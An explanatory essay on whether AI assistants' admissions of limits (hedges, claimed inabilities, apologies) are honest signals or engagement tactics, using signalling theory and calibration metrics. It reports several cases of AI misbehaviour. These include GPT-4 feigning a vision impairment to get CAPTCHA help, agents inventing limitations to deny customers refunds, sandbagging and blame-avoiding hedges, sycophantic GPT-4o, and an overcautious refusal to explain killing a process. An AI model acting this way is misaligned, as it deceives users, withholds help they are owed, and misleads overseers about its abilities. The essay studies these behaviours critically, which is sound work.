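# When an AI assistant's admission of its limits is honest and when it is an engagement tactic

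## What assistants say about their limits and how they learn to say it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained to hold conversations, answer questions and carry out tasks. Their replies often contain limitation statements, which present the assistant's knowledge or ability as limited, such as "I'm not sure", "I can't open that file" or "this is hard for me". Such a statement is an honest signal if it appears because the limit is real, and an engagement tactic if it persists because of its effect on the listener, whether or not the limit exists. The term "tactic" here does not imply intention.

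Suppose a user asks for the date of a performance and the assistant replies, "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." The reply comes from a set of examples in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), for which five people rated how confident each sentence sounded. Their ratings for this one ranged from 45 to 65 out of 100, so readers notice moderate doubt, but they can't tell from the wording what caused it. The model may give a different date each time someone repeats the question, in which case the hedge is informative. It may give the same correct date every time and add "if I recall correctly" because people often write that way about dates. Or it may hedge because judges preferred a modest tone during training. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found no earlier work that treated performed hesitancy and genuine marking of doubt as separate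 categories.

### Five kinds of limitation statement

Limitation statements make different claims, so different facts would make them true.

| Kind | Example | Fact that would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on an answer | "I think it's Nouakchott." | The answer has a real chance of being wrong. |
| "I don't know", or a clarifying question | "I can't confirm the date." "Which Springfield do you mean?" | The model has no answer better than a guess, or the request has several readings that call for different answers. |
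| Claim about ability | "I can't open that link." | The system, with the tools it has, would fail if it tried. |
| Report of difficulty | "This is hard for me." | The model fails more often, or needs more attempts, on this sort of task than on others. |
| Displayed struggle, including apology | "Wait, hmm." "Sorry, I keep failing." | The work has gone wrong in the way the text shows. |

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. The examples in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) include "to the best of my recollection" and "my tentative answer is". One answer is rarely enough to check a hedge, because a speaker can be unsure and still be right. Someone unsure of the capital of Mauritania can fairly write "I think it's Nouakchott", even though that is correct. Hedges are also imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer,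 Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, cites studies in which "possible" stood for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. A sentence without a hedge also conveys a level of confidence. Five raters gave between 70 and 85 to a plain sentence with no marker of confidence.

An assistant that says "I don't know" may have the information and be withholding it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, discuss an assistant instructed to keep its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) secret. If a user asks about the prompt, "I don't know" is false, but the assistant can keep the secret truthfully by saying "I can't say." They predict that training a model to give the false answer would make it more willing to lie elsewhere.

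When an assistant says it "can't" do something, it may mean either that it is unable to or that it is not allowed to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, reproduces an early chat model's reply to a question about killing a Linux process, the routine way to stop a program. The model answered that it "cannot provide instructions" on harming processes "or any other living being". Nothing suggests it was unable to help; the word "kill" had triggered a refusal. Later in 2023, Claude 2.1 responded to a similar request by saying that it "should not" help, which was no more useful but did not claim inability.

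It is sometimes unclear whether an assistant really has the limit it claims. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) documents a long conversation in which a user came to suspect that a model repeatedly cited "lack of information" when the real reason was a rule against criticising its provider. One transcript is not enough to establish whether the user was right. The coding rules in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) count claiming a limit the assistant doesn't have as misrepresentation, just like claiming an ability it doesn't have.

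Assistants often do not mention their real limits. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) categorizes replies from logged conversations in which users asked for something the model could not do. The model sometimes refused or added qualifications, sometimes steered the user to a different task, sometimes pretended to comply, and sometimes attempted the task without mentioning the limit.

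Reports of difficulty describe the task and leave open whether any particular answer is wrong. They can be partly true and still misleading. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". The model had failed, but nobody could have solved the puzzle. An accurate reply would have attributed the failure to the puzzle.

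An assistant displays struggle when it shows effort, doubt or distress while working, rather than only reporting that the task is difficult. A mild example is "wait, hmm" in the middle of a calculation. In the same tests, Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models, produced "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem" and, at the extreme, incoherent strings of capitals and sad faces. In August 2025 users posted Gemini replies that repeated "I am a disgrace" over and over. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) reports that Google product lead Logan Kilpatrick blamed an "annoying infinite looping bug". If that is right, repeating the phrase added no information about the task. Emotional wording also adds a claim about feelings, which there is no agreed way to check, whereas a claim to have failed can be checked.

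An apology implies that the speaker made an error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), on chatbot apologies, uses the term "rote apology" for one that is entirely scripted and triggered by mechanical conditions, and notes that chatbots sometimes apologise merely for being language models. If a user can trigger an apology just by typing "that's wrong", the apology shows only that the user typed it. In one test, Soligo and colleagues ask a model for the capital of France, then reject its answer twice, whatever it is. A model that apologised there for answering "Paris" would be admitting to a mistake it had not made.

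### How an assistant acquires these phrases

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text, including books, news, code and forum threads. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered in two sentences.

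A base model therefore learns to write about doubt from how people write about it, and people hedge for several reasons besides being unsure. Ulmer and colleagues list some from linguistics. Speakers hedge to be polite, turning "You misunderstood this paragraph" into "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", and they do so more with managers, teachers and parents than with equals. They hedge more when the consequences are serious. They also hedge to protect themselves, since a firm claim invites more scrutiny if it proves wrong. An expert may write "I would suggest" out of modesty, without having any doubts. A model that learns to predict such text learns to hedge in all these situations, not only when the writer is unsure.

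Models also seem to learn from human text which social occasions call for comments on certainty. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models under different role-plays. With no role-play, most models either did not state their certainty or stated it only in words or only in numbers. When playing a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always commented on it, often in both forms. The questions were identical, so the change cannot have come from what the models knew. The survey also found a moderate correlation (Kendall's τ, a rank measure, of 0.33 to 0.53) between how often markers of certainty occur in various collections of text and how often the models used them. That evidence is weaker because the companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included those collections.

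Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". When an older model writes the examples, a newer one can pick up its verbal habits.

Preference training comes next. The model produces several answers to a prompt and a judge, human or automated, picks the better one. In the classic version, developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score *r*, by minimising

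−log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer)),

where σ squeezes the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that the judge would pick the preferred answer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, trains on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers themselves. Neither method contains a term for whether a hedge was true. The truth of "I'm not certain" affects training only as far as the judge noticed it and cared.

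Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program, rather than a judge, can check the answer, such as by running a unit test on code or looking for an exact match to a sum. Verma (2026) says in *What Broke & Why* that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and checkable rewards teach judgment. A program that checks only the final answer doesn't score tone, but rewarding that answer can make the whole response more likely, including any "wait, hmm" that came before it.

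When a reward applies to a whole answer, training can reinforce a habit of speech that nobody intended. Preference training is the stage most prone to this because tone is much of what its judges respond to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to answers outside the personality, and OpenAI found many creature words in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. "I might be wrong, but" could spread the same way, and it would be far harder to spot because it is so often appropriate.

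Lambert lists hedging, self-doubt and over-apologising among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, in which a model keeps gaining reward while its answers get worse. He adds that the source of these failures is still an open research question. Training can also discourage hedging, since Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that human judges were biased against answers that express uncertainty.

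Training can change how a model writes about its failures almost completely while leaving its ability the same. Soligo and colleagues had base and post-trained versions of three openly available model families continue the same partly written replies. The base versions expressed broadly similar amounts of frustration, but post-training raised it in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening was calm, post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the other two post-trained models. Further training on just 280 preference pairs cut Gemma's high-frustration replies in the main tests from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss of mathematical or reasoning ability.

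Marks and colleagues put more weight on pre-training. They think the model predicts how a human-like character in the assistant's position would behave, and that such a character would get frustrated. They know of nothing in the post-training of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that would directly reward expressions of frustration. The two accounts are compatible, since the model could learn the behaviour from human text and post-training could then strengthen or weaken it. But not knowing of an incentive is weak evidence that none exists, since OpenAI did not know about its goblin reward until it investigated.

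### Trust, reliance and engagement

A single statement can affect a listener's trust, reliance and engagement, and it can raise one while lowering another. Trust is the belief that the assistant is competent and honest. Reliance is acting on its answer. Engagement is staying in the conversation longer or coming back for another one.

Zhou and colleagues measured reliance with a trivia game. Participants saw a question about a capital city and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain, but chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening was uncertain.

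A hedge that makes people rely less on an answer may still build trust. In research on human speakers reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, confident people persuade at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge holds up better. In one study they cite, people found "It is 60% certain" more trustworthy and "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging. Both phrasings give the same number, so a developer who selected for likeable answers would get more of the "I am" phrasing without any gain in accuracy. That study was not about AI assistants, though, so the preference may not transfer to them.

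Engagement and approval are much easier for a company to record than trust. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it tested the update on a small number of users, tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The model turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

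## What makes an admission honest and what makes it a tactic

An assistant may say "I'm not sure" because its answer is unreliable, because people like to hear it, or for both reasons. Economists and biologists use signalling theory to study the general problem of why a listener should believe a speaker who might gain from misleading them.

### Signals that cost too much to fake

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how able applicants are before hiring them. The employer can see some traits that applicants cannot change, such as age, and others that they can, such as education. Spence used the word "signals" only for the changeable traits, and argued that a signal separates able applicants from less able ones only if it is easier for the able ones to acquire.

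In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the first group y, counting effort as well as money, and costs the second group y/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least k units and a wage of 1 to everyone else, so reaching k raises any worker's wage by 1. If k is between 1 and 2, that raise is less than the cost to the less able workers, which is k, but more than the cost to the abler ones, which is k/2. Only the abler workers get the education, so the employer can tell the two groups apart, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

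Spence adds that a worker need not think of herself as signalling, because the choice she makes in response to the wages on offer is informative anyway. A language model's words could likewise inform people without its intending to, provided that something makes the false version harder to produce than the true one.

In the 1970s, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea for animals, called the handicap principle. On this view, a peacock's train is a reliable sign of health because only a bird in good condition can bear the burden of growing it. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* recounts that biologists disputed the idea until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model, from which he concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap. Later work has undercut that conclusion. One review, *The Handicap Principle*, calls the principle an "erroneous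 hypothesis" in its full title, and the model in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* has stable honest signals that don't burden the sender or even benefit it. According to *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, honest signals that burden the sender little can last if faking them would do the faker enough harm or bring it little enough benefit.

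The penalty for faking a signal can also come afterward. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) gives the example of male sparrows whose plumage signals social dominance. A bird whose plumage turns out to be misleading faces harassment, fights or exclusion. People similarly punish liars through reputation, and gossip makes the penalty much larger because a lie told to one person can damage the liar's standing with many.

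Computer-written text weakens signals that rely on effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, argue that a human apology convinces partly because thinking it through takes work, which someone who didn't value the relationship would be unlikely to do. They cite experiments in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when its writer had relied heavily on AI. An assistant's own apology takes no such effort, so its length and warmth aren't evidence of sincerity. But Wojtowicz and DeDeo also describe proof based on knowledge, in which someone does something they would be very unlikely to do without knowing the relevant facts. By this standard, "I added the tax twice in row 14" is a better admission than "I'm so sorry, I got that wrong." An assistant could write the general apology without having found any error, but the specific admission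 is hard to get right by luck and easy to check.

### When free words can inform

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no money or effort and commits the sender to nothing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such a message can be believed, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. A company called Rayco wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Suppose Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and stressed in one above it. She then wants Rayco to know the truth, so Rayco can believe her when she says "my ability is low". Now suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, so she wants it either way. She would then claim high ability whatever the truth, and Rayco would learn nothing from the claim.

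Most real cases fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In the model, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, the most informative report possible gets better as the two parties' preferences get closer.

An economics lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest case. The truth, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to t, but the sender wants t + b, where b is a known bias. Suppose the sender says "low" when t is below some cut-off c and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the receiver picks the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "high", the receiver picks the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. The sender will stick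 to this rule only if the two messages are equally attractive when t is exactly c, so the sender's preferred action, c + b, must lie halfway between the receiver's two responses:

c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

The cut-off has to be above 0, so b must be below ¼. With a larger bias, no message can carry information.

The receiver can also ignore everything the sender says, and then it doesn't matter what the sender says. Economists call this babbling. It is always possible in theory, however well the parties' interests match. Farrell and Rabin think it is implausible between people who share a language. Listeners usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

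Listeners can have reasons besides shared interests to believe cheap talk. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, cite earlier research in which credibility came from a reliable track record, reputation or repeated dealings. In those settings, a speaker who misleads people now loses something later.

### What a hedge costs a language model

Adding "I think" to an answer takes a model almost no extra computation, whether or not it has the answer. In Spence's example, education was informative because it was harder for less productive workers to get, and a hedge has no such difference in difficulty. Any penalty for hedging has to come from training or from reputation.

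Reputation affects a model less directly than it affects a person. A user's annoyance at an invented limit usually doesn't affect the assistant's next conversation. The company's reputation can suffer, but that changes the model only if the company notices the false hedges and changes the training. Preference training can penalize false hedges much sooner, but a judge who doesn't know the right answer can't tell a needless hedge from a justified one.

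The formula from the lecture roughly shows how a biased reward would change the meaning of "I'm not sure" while leaving it informative. If training favours sounding 0.1 more confident than is warranted, the assistant says "I'm not sure" only when its answer has less than a 30% chance of being right. It gives an answer with a 35% chance in the same tone as a near certainty. If training instead favours sounding 0.1 less confident than is warranted, the cut-off moves to 70%, and "I'm not sure" covers everything from a wild guess to an answer that is probably right.

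This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real assistant. The model assumes that the listener knows the size of the bias and that the speaker chooses each message for its payoff. But most users do not know what a company rewarded, which may change with the next update. A trained assistant also keeps repeating what earned reward in training, even if its users have learned to discount it.

### Defining an honest signal and a tactic

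A limitation statement is an honest signal if it meets three conditions:

- It varies with the limit. The assistant makes the statement more often when the limit is present than when it is absent.
- Its cause is a state of the system that carries information about the limit, such as an error returned by a tool or an internal estimate that the answer is weak.
- It disappears when someone removes the limit and leaves everything else alone, for instance by supplying the missing document or switching on web access.

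Each condition rules out cases the others might allow. Requiring the admission to vary with the limit rules out a warning that appears under every answer. Requiring the limit to cause the admission rules out coincidences. Suppose an operator tells an assistant to say "I can't see your account" on weekends, and the account system happens to be down on weekends. The statement is true and varies with the limit, but the assistant makes it because of the instruction, not the outage.

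Removing a limit shows whether an admission was a response to the limit or to something associated with it. An assistant might hedge on every question about rare diseases because medical writers do. It might also get many of those questions wrong, so the topic carries some information about the chance of error. But if a developer taught the model the right answers and it kept hedging, that would show that the topic had prompted the hedges rather than the model's ignorance.

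The conditions describe a pattern over many cases. A hedge can be an honest signal even if it sometimes accompanies a correct answer, just as a thermometer with some random error still measures temperature.

An assistant's statement about its limits is an engagement tactic to the extent that it depends on how listeners react. If users and judges stopped responding to it with warmth, leniency or concessions, the assistant would make the statement less often, even though the limit stayed the same. Those reactions may come from the person in the conversation or from judges who rated similar replies months earlier. "Engagement" here includes getting help or getting someone to drop a request, as well as keeping them talking.

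Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, likewise leave intention out of their definition of deception, which is output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. Their example is a model's false claim to a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, have learned to agree with users, or have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. Because the wording is the same in all three cases, Shi and colleagues conclude that the cases differ in what best explains the output, and that researchers have to establish this with evidence, for example by changing the model's incentives or taking internal measurements.

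An admission can be both an honest signal and a tactic, because whether it is honest depends on what triggers it on a given occasion, while whether it is a tactic depends on why the assistant keeps making such admissions.

| | Does not depend on listeners' reactions | Depends on listeners' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the three conditions** | "I couldn't open the file", after a tool error, whoever is reading | A hedge that appears when an answer is weak, and that lasted through training because judges liked candour |
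| **Fails at least one condition** | "If I recall correctly" before every date, copied from human writing | "This one is hard for me too" on easy tasks, because users warm to it |

The hedge in the top right cell is both honest and a tactic. A weak answer triggers it, and the model has the habit because judges approve of hedging.

### "Training rewards it, so it isn't honest"

A sceptic might dismiss all limitation statements from trained models with an argument like this:

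1. Assistants make limitation statements because training rewarded them for doing so.
2. If a speaker makes a statement because of a reward, the speaker does not make it because it is true.
3. An honest statement is one that the speaker makes because it is true.
4. So assistants' limitation statements are not honest.

Step 1 is only partly right. Base models already hedge, and some training discourages it. But training determines which hedging habits survive, so the sceptic could make the weaker claim that the statements persist because training rewards them. Step 3 is close to the condition on causes above, and there is little reason to contest it here.

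The argument fails at step 2 because a reward can depend on whether the statement is true. In the first version of the example, Sally tells Rayco the truth about her ability because she benefits when Rayco gets it right. Her motive is self-interested, but what she says still depends on her ability, so Rayco can rely on it. Developers can do something similar by scoring a model's stated confidence against whether its answer was right. The model then reports its confidence because of the reward, but the number it gives depends on how likely it is to be right.

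Step 2 would also rule out most human honesty. Marsili argues that people tell the truth partly because they gain standing from being reliable and lose it when they are caught lying. A doctor may have learned to say "I don't know what this rash is" because her teachers praised such admissions, but her patient still has good reason to believe her.

The sceptic is still right that the target of the reward determines what the words mean. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and Rayco would learn just as much if it understood the code. Words get their meaning from what they correlate with. If training rewards "I'm not certain" when the answer is wrong, the phrase comes to mean that the answer is probably wrong. If judges reward it in medical conversations, it comes to mean that the topic is medical. If they reward it whenever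 a user seems to enjoy modesty, it comes to mean that the user seems to enjoy modesty. A user who knew only the dictionary meaning would misread the phrase in the last two cases.

Training may reward something other than what the developer intended. A company can ask judges to prefer honest expressions of doubt, but a judge who cannot check the answer can only prefer expressions that sound honest. Sceptics are therefore right to ask how a model was trained before trusting its modesty, though this concern doesn't show that the modesty is false.

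### "It's accurate, so it's honest"

The opposite mistake is to infer honesty from a good record. If an assistant is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, its stated confidence is calibrated, but it isn't necessarily reporting something about itself.

Calibration alone isn't enough to make an admission honest. An assistant that gets 70% of questions right can say "70% sure" every time and be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but users still can't tell which answers to check. Its admission fails the condition that the statement must vary with the limit.

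Lin, Hilton and Evans raise the harder objection that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. For example, an assistant might copy the confidence of a careful pharmacist, who is sure about common drugs and doubtful about rare ones. If the assistant's own knowledge has the same gaps, its stated confidence will match its accuracy and will also vary from question to question. If it then gets a reliable database of rare drugs, its answers will improve, but the copied doubts will remain. Before it got the database, the imitator would have been as useful as an honest assistant to a user deciding which answers to double-check.

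Lin and colleagues define honesty more strictly than the three conditions do. They call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and doesn't misrepresent any of it. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to answer elementary mathematics questions and state its confidence in words or percentages. It stayed moderately calibrated on types of question that differed from its training.

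They had several reasons to doubt that this was imitation. GPT-3's abilities differed greatly from people's. It beat most humans on a computer security quiz but was much worse at multiplying small numbers, so human expressions of confidence about arithmetic would have been a poor guide to its errors. Simple cues such as the size of the numbers in the question could not explain the results. They also found that, even before this training, GPT-3's internal representations distinguished reasonably well between questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong, but they had only tentative evidence that the trained model used this information.

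This is a good reply to the suggestion that GPT-3 copied people. It is weaker against the possibility that the model used cues nobody thought to check to learn which kinds of question it tends to answer badly. Whether that would count as dishonest depends on how closely the cues follow the model's real weaknesses. Researchers can test this by removing a weakness and seeing whether the stated doubt disappears too.

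### Hard cases

In a 2023 test, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. Shi and colleagues classify this as strategic deception, a label they reserve for cases with evidence that the system had an objective, represented misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selected the output on that basis. The claim was also clearly a tactic under the definition above, since GPT-4 made it for its effect on the helper. GPT-4 may well have been unable to solve the puzzle by itself, and "I can't solve this" could have been an honest signal. But the claim it made was still dishonest, because GPT-4 did not have the limit it named.

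Customer-service agents can falsely claim that they can't do something, too. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models on 112 cases that combine fictional companies with rules from real laws and store policies. In 64 cases, the rules entitle the customer to what they want, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model what the company owes the customer, without any business pressure. They score only the conversations where the model answered correctly, so ignorance can't explain a later denial.

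The researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to deceive a customer whose $520 sofa had never arrived. The model said "we can't initiate a dispute on our end for non-delivery", although the customer was entitled to one. Kimi-K2.5, also instructed to deceive, told another customer, "This isn't a policy I'm applying; it's a technical limitation." The model had invented the limitation, but the company did not owe that customer anything. An assistant can therefore give a dishonest reason for a correct refusal.

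Models also make false claims without being told to lie. When the researchers gave them only a private business goal, the models made false claims in about a quarter of the scored conversations on average. GPT-5.5 made none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half. With no conflicting goal, none of the 16 models with published control results had a rate above 2.1%. These figures also count invented fees and deadlines, so they don't measure how common invented inabilities are. They do show that the business goal, not ignorance of the rules, accounts for most of the false claims.

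The agents lied about as often to simulated customers who started out suspicious as to those who started out trusting. So a tactic can depend on what listeners tend to do without being adapted to each one. Among the 11 models that lied most, the lies succeeded about 18% of the time with suspicious customers and 58% with trusting ones.

A fixed disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" fails differently. It is true, and it may be useful to someone who has never used an assistant, but if it appears under every answer, it cannot help anyone decide which answer to doubt. Similarly, the sender in the MIT lecture who always gives the same message leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged. Such a disclaimer is not an honest signal of any particular limit, but it is a tactic only if it would be dropped without a reaction such as fewer complaints or less legal exposure.

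The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* helps to separate this case from the invented inabilities. For Frankfurt, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. We can apply this to a language model without claiming anything about what the model cares about. Its limitation statements are bullshit in a behavioural sense if they would appear whether or not the limit existed. Bullshit of this kind can be less informative than consistent lying. If Sally always said "low" when her ability was high and "high" when it was low, Rayco could work out the code, but nobody can decode statements that have no connection to the facts. A disclaimer on every answer is an odd example because it also happens to be true, but it still fits Frankfurt's concept because a speaker who is indifferent to the truth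 is sometimes right.

Speakers can also express doubt to avoid accountability. Marsili describes a trade-off in which confident statements persuade more than hedged ones but put more of the speaker's reputation at risk. Speakers can exploit this by wording a statement so that they can later deny what they meant, like a driver who hints at a bribe by telling a police officer that "maybe the best thing would be to take care of the ticket here". An assistant that adds "this may not be accurate" to answers it nearly always gets right is protected in a similar way, because the warning excuses the wrong answers and nobody minds it on the right ones.

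This is a form of strategic underconfidence, in which a speaker presents less confidence or ability than it has because it benefits from doing so. Shi and colleagues classify underclaiming abilities, which AI safety researchers call sandbagging, as deception. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test for false content, but only three touch on statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. A test for false content can easily miss a needless hedge, because "this may not be accurate" is hardly ever false.

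Training could teach an assistant to hedge everything without any plan to avoid blame. If judges punish confident errors severely and unnecessary hedges hardly at all, hedging everything is the safest policy. One sign of this would be an assistant that expresses more doubt when an error would cause more trouble, even though the chance of error is the same. That sign is not conclusive, since a careful adviser might mention a 2% risk of error for a drug dose and leave it out for a film recommendation. If asked, though, the adviser would give the same estimate for both, while an assistant that was avoiding blame would report a higher risk for the dose.

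Sceptics and optimists are both most likely to misjudge an admission that is true and also charms people. Suppose an assistant says "I'm honestly terrible at crosswords", it really is, and training preserved the remark because users found it endearing. If the remark meets the three conditions, it is an honest signal despite its charm. It is also a tactic, which affects how far anyone should trust it in future. Users may reward admissions of endearing weaknesses more than embarrassing ones, so the same assistant might never mention that it read only half of a document. And if the next version is good at crosswords, users may still like the remark, and they would then be rewarding a false claim.

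## Whether stated doubt tracks error

An admission of doubt can be an honest signal only if it appears more often when the assistant is likely to be wrong. To test this, researchers collect many answers, record how much doubt each expressed, and check whether the doubtful answers were wrong more often. Many researchers ask the assistant to state its confidence as a percentage, because percentages are easier to score than words.

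### Scoring ten answers by hand

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer. Let *p* be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The last column shows what would happen if the assistant gave the same ten answers but said "70% sure" every time.

| Answer | Stated confidence *p* | Result | (*p* − *y*)² | (*p* − *y*)² if *p* is always 0.7 |
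|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Total | | 7 right | 1.26 | 2.10 |

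An assistant is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. For every value of *p*,

P(right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

The assistant in the table does not meet this standard. It was right on five of the six answers it gave with 90% confidence (83%), both of those it gave with 60% confidence and neither of those it gave with 20% confidence. With so few answers, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance, so real tests use hundreds.

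Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps. Researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of all the answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|.

With one bin per confidence level, the ten answers give 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. Perfect calibration would give 0.

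The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If we used only two bins, one for confidence below 50% and one for everything else, the ECE would fall to 0.08, because overconfidence at 90% would partly cancel underconfidence at 60%. With a single bin it would be 0, since average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. The ECE can also depend on which bin borderline values go into. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test of AI systems on medical questions, notes that several models often give probabilities exactly on the edge between two bins.

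The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared differences between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)².

The Brier score for the ten answers is 1.26 ÷ 10 = 0.126, and lower is better. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so answer 6 alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the total. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a speaker gets the best score on average by reporting its true confidence.

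AUROC measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is a simpler way to calculate it. Pair every right answer with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers).

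The ten answers make 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, with 14 wins, 5 ties and 2 losses. Counting each tie as half a win, the AUROC is 16.5 ÷ 21 = 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving every percentage would change the assistant's calibration but leave its AUROC at 0.79.

### Why "70% sure" can be accurate and useless

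The assistant that always says "70% sure" is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, because seven of them are right. It scores worse on the other two measures.

| | Varied confidence | Always 70% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.21 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.5 |

Suppose a user has time to check two answers. With the varied percentages, the user would check the two 20% answers and find both wrong. With "70% sure" on every answer, the user would have to pick two at random and would find 0.6 errors on average.

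*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together because a calibration score alone would hide this difference. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared methods for estimating confidence and found that some reached an ECE near zero just by flattening the scores.

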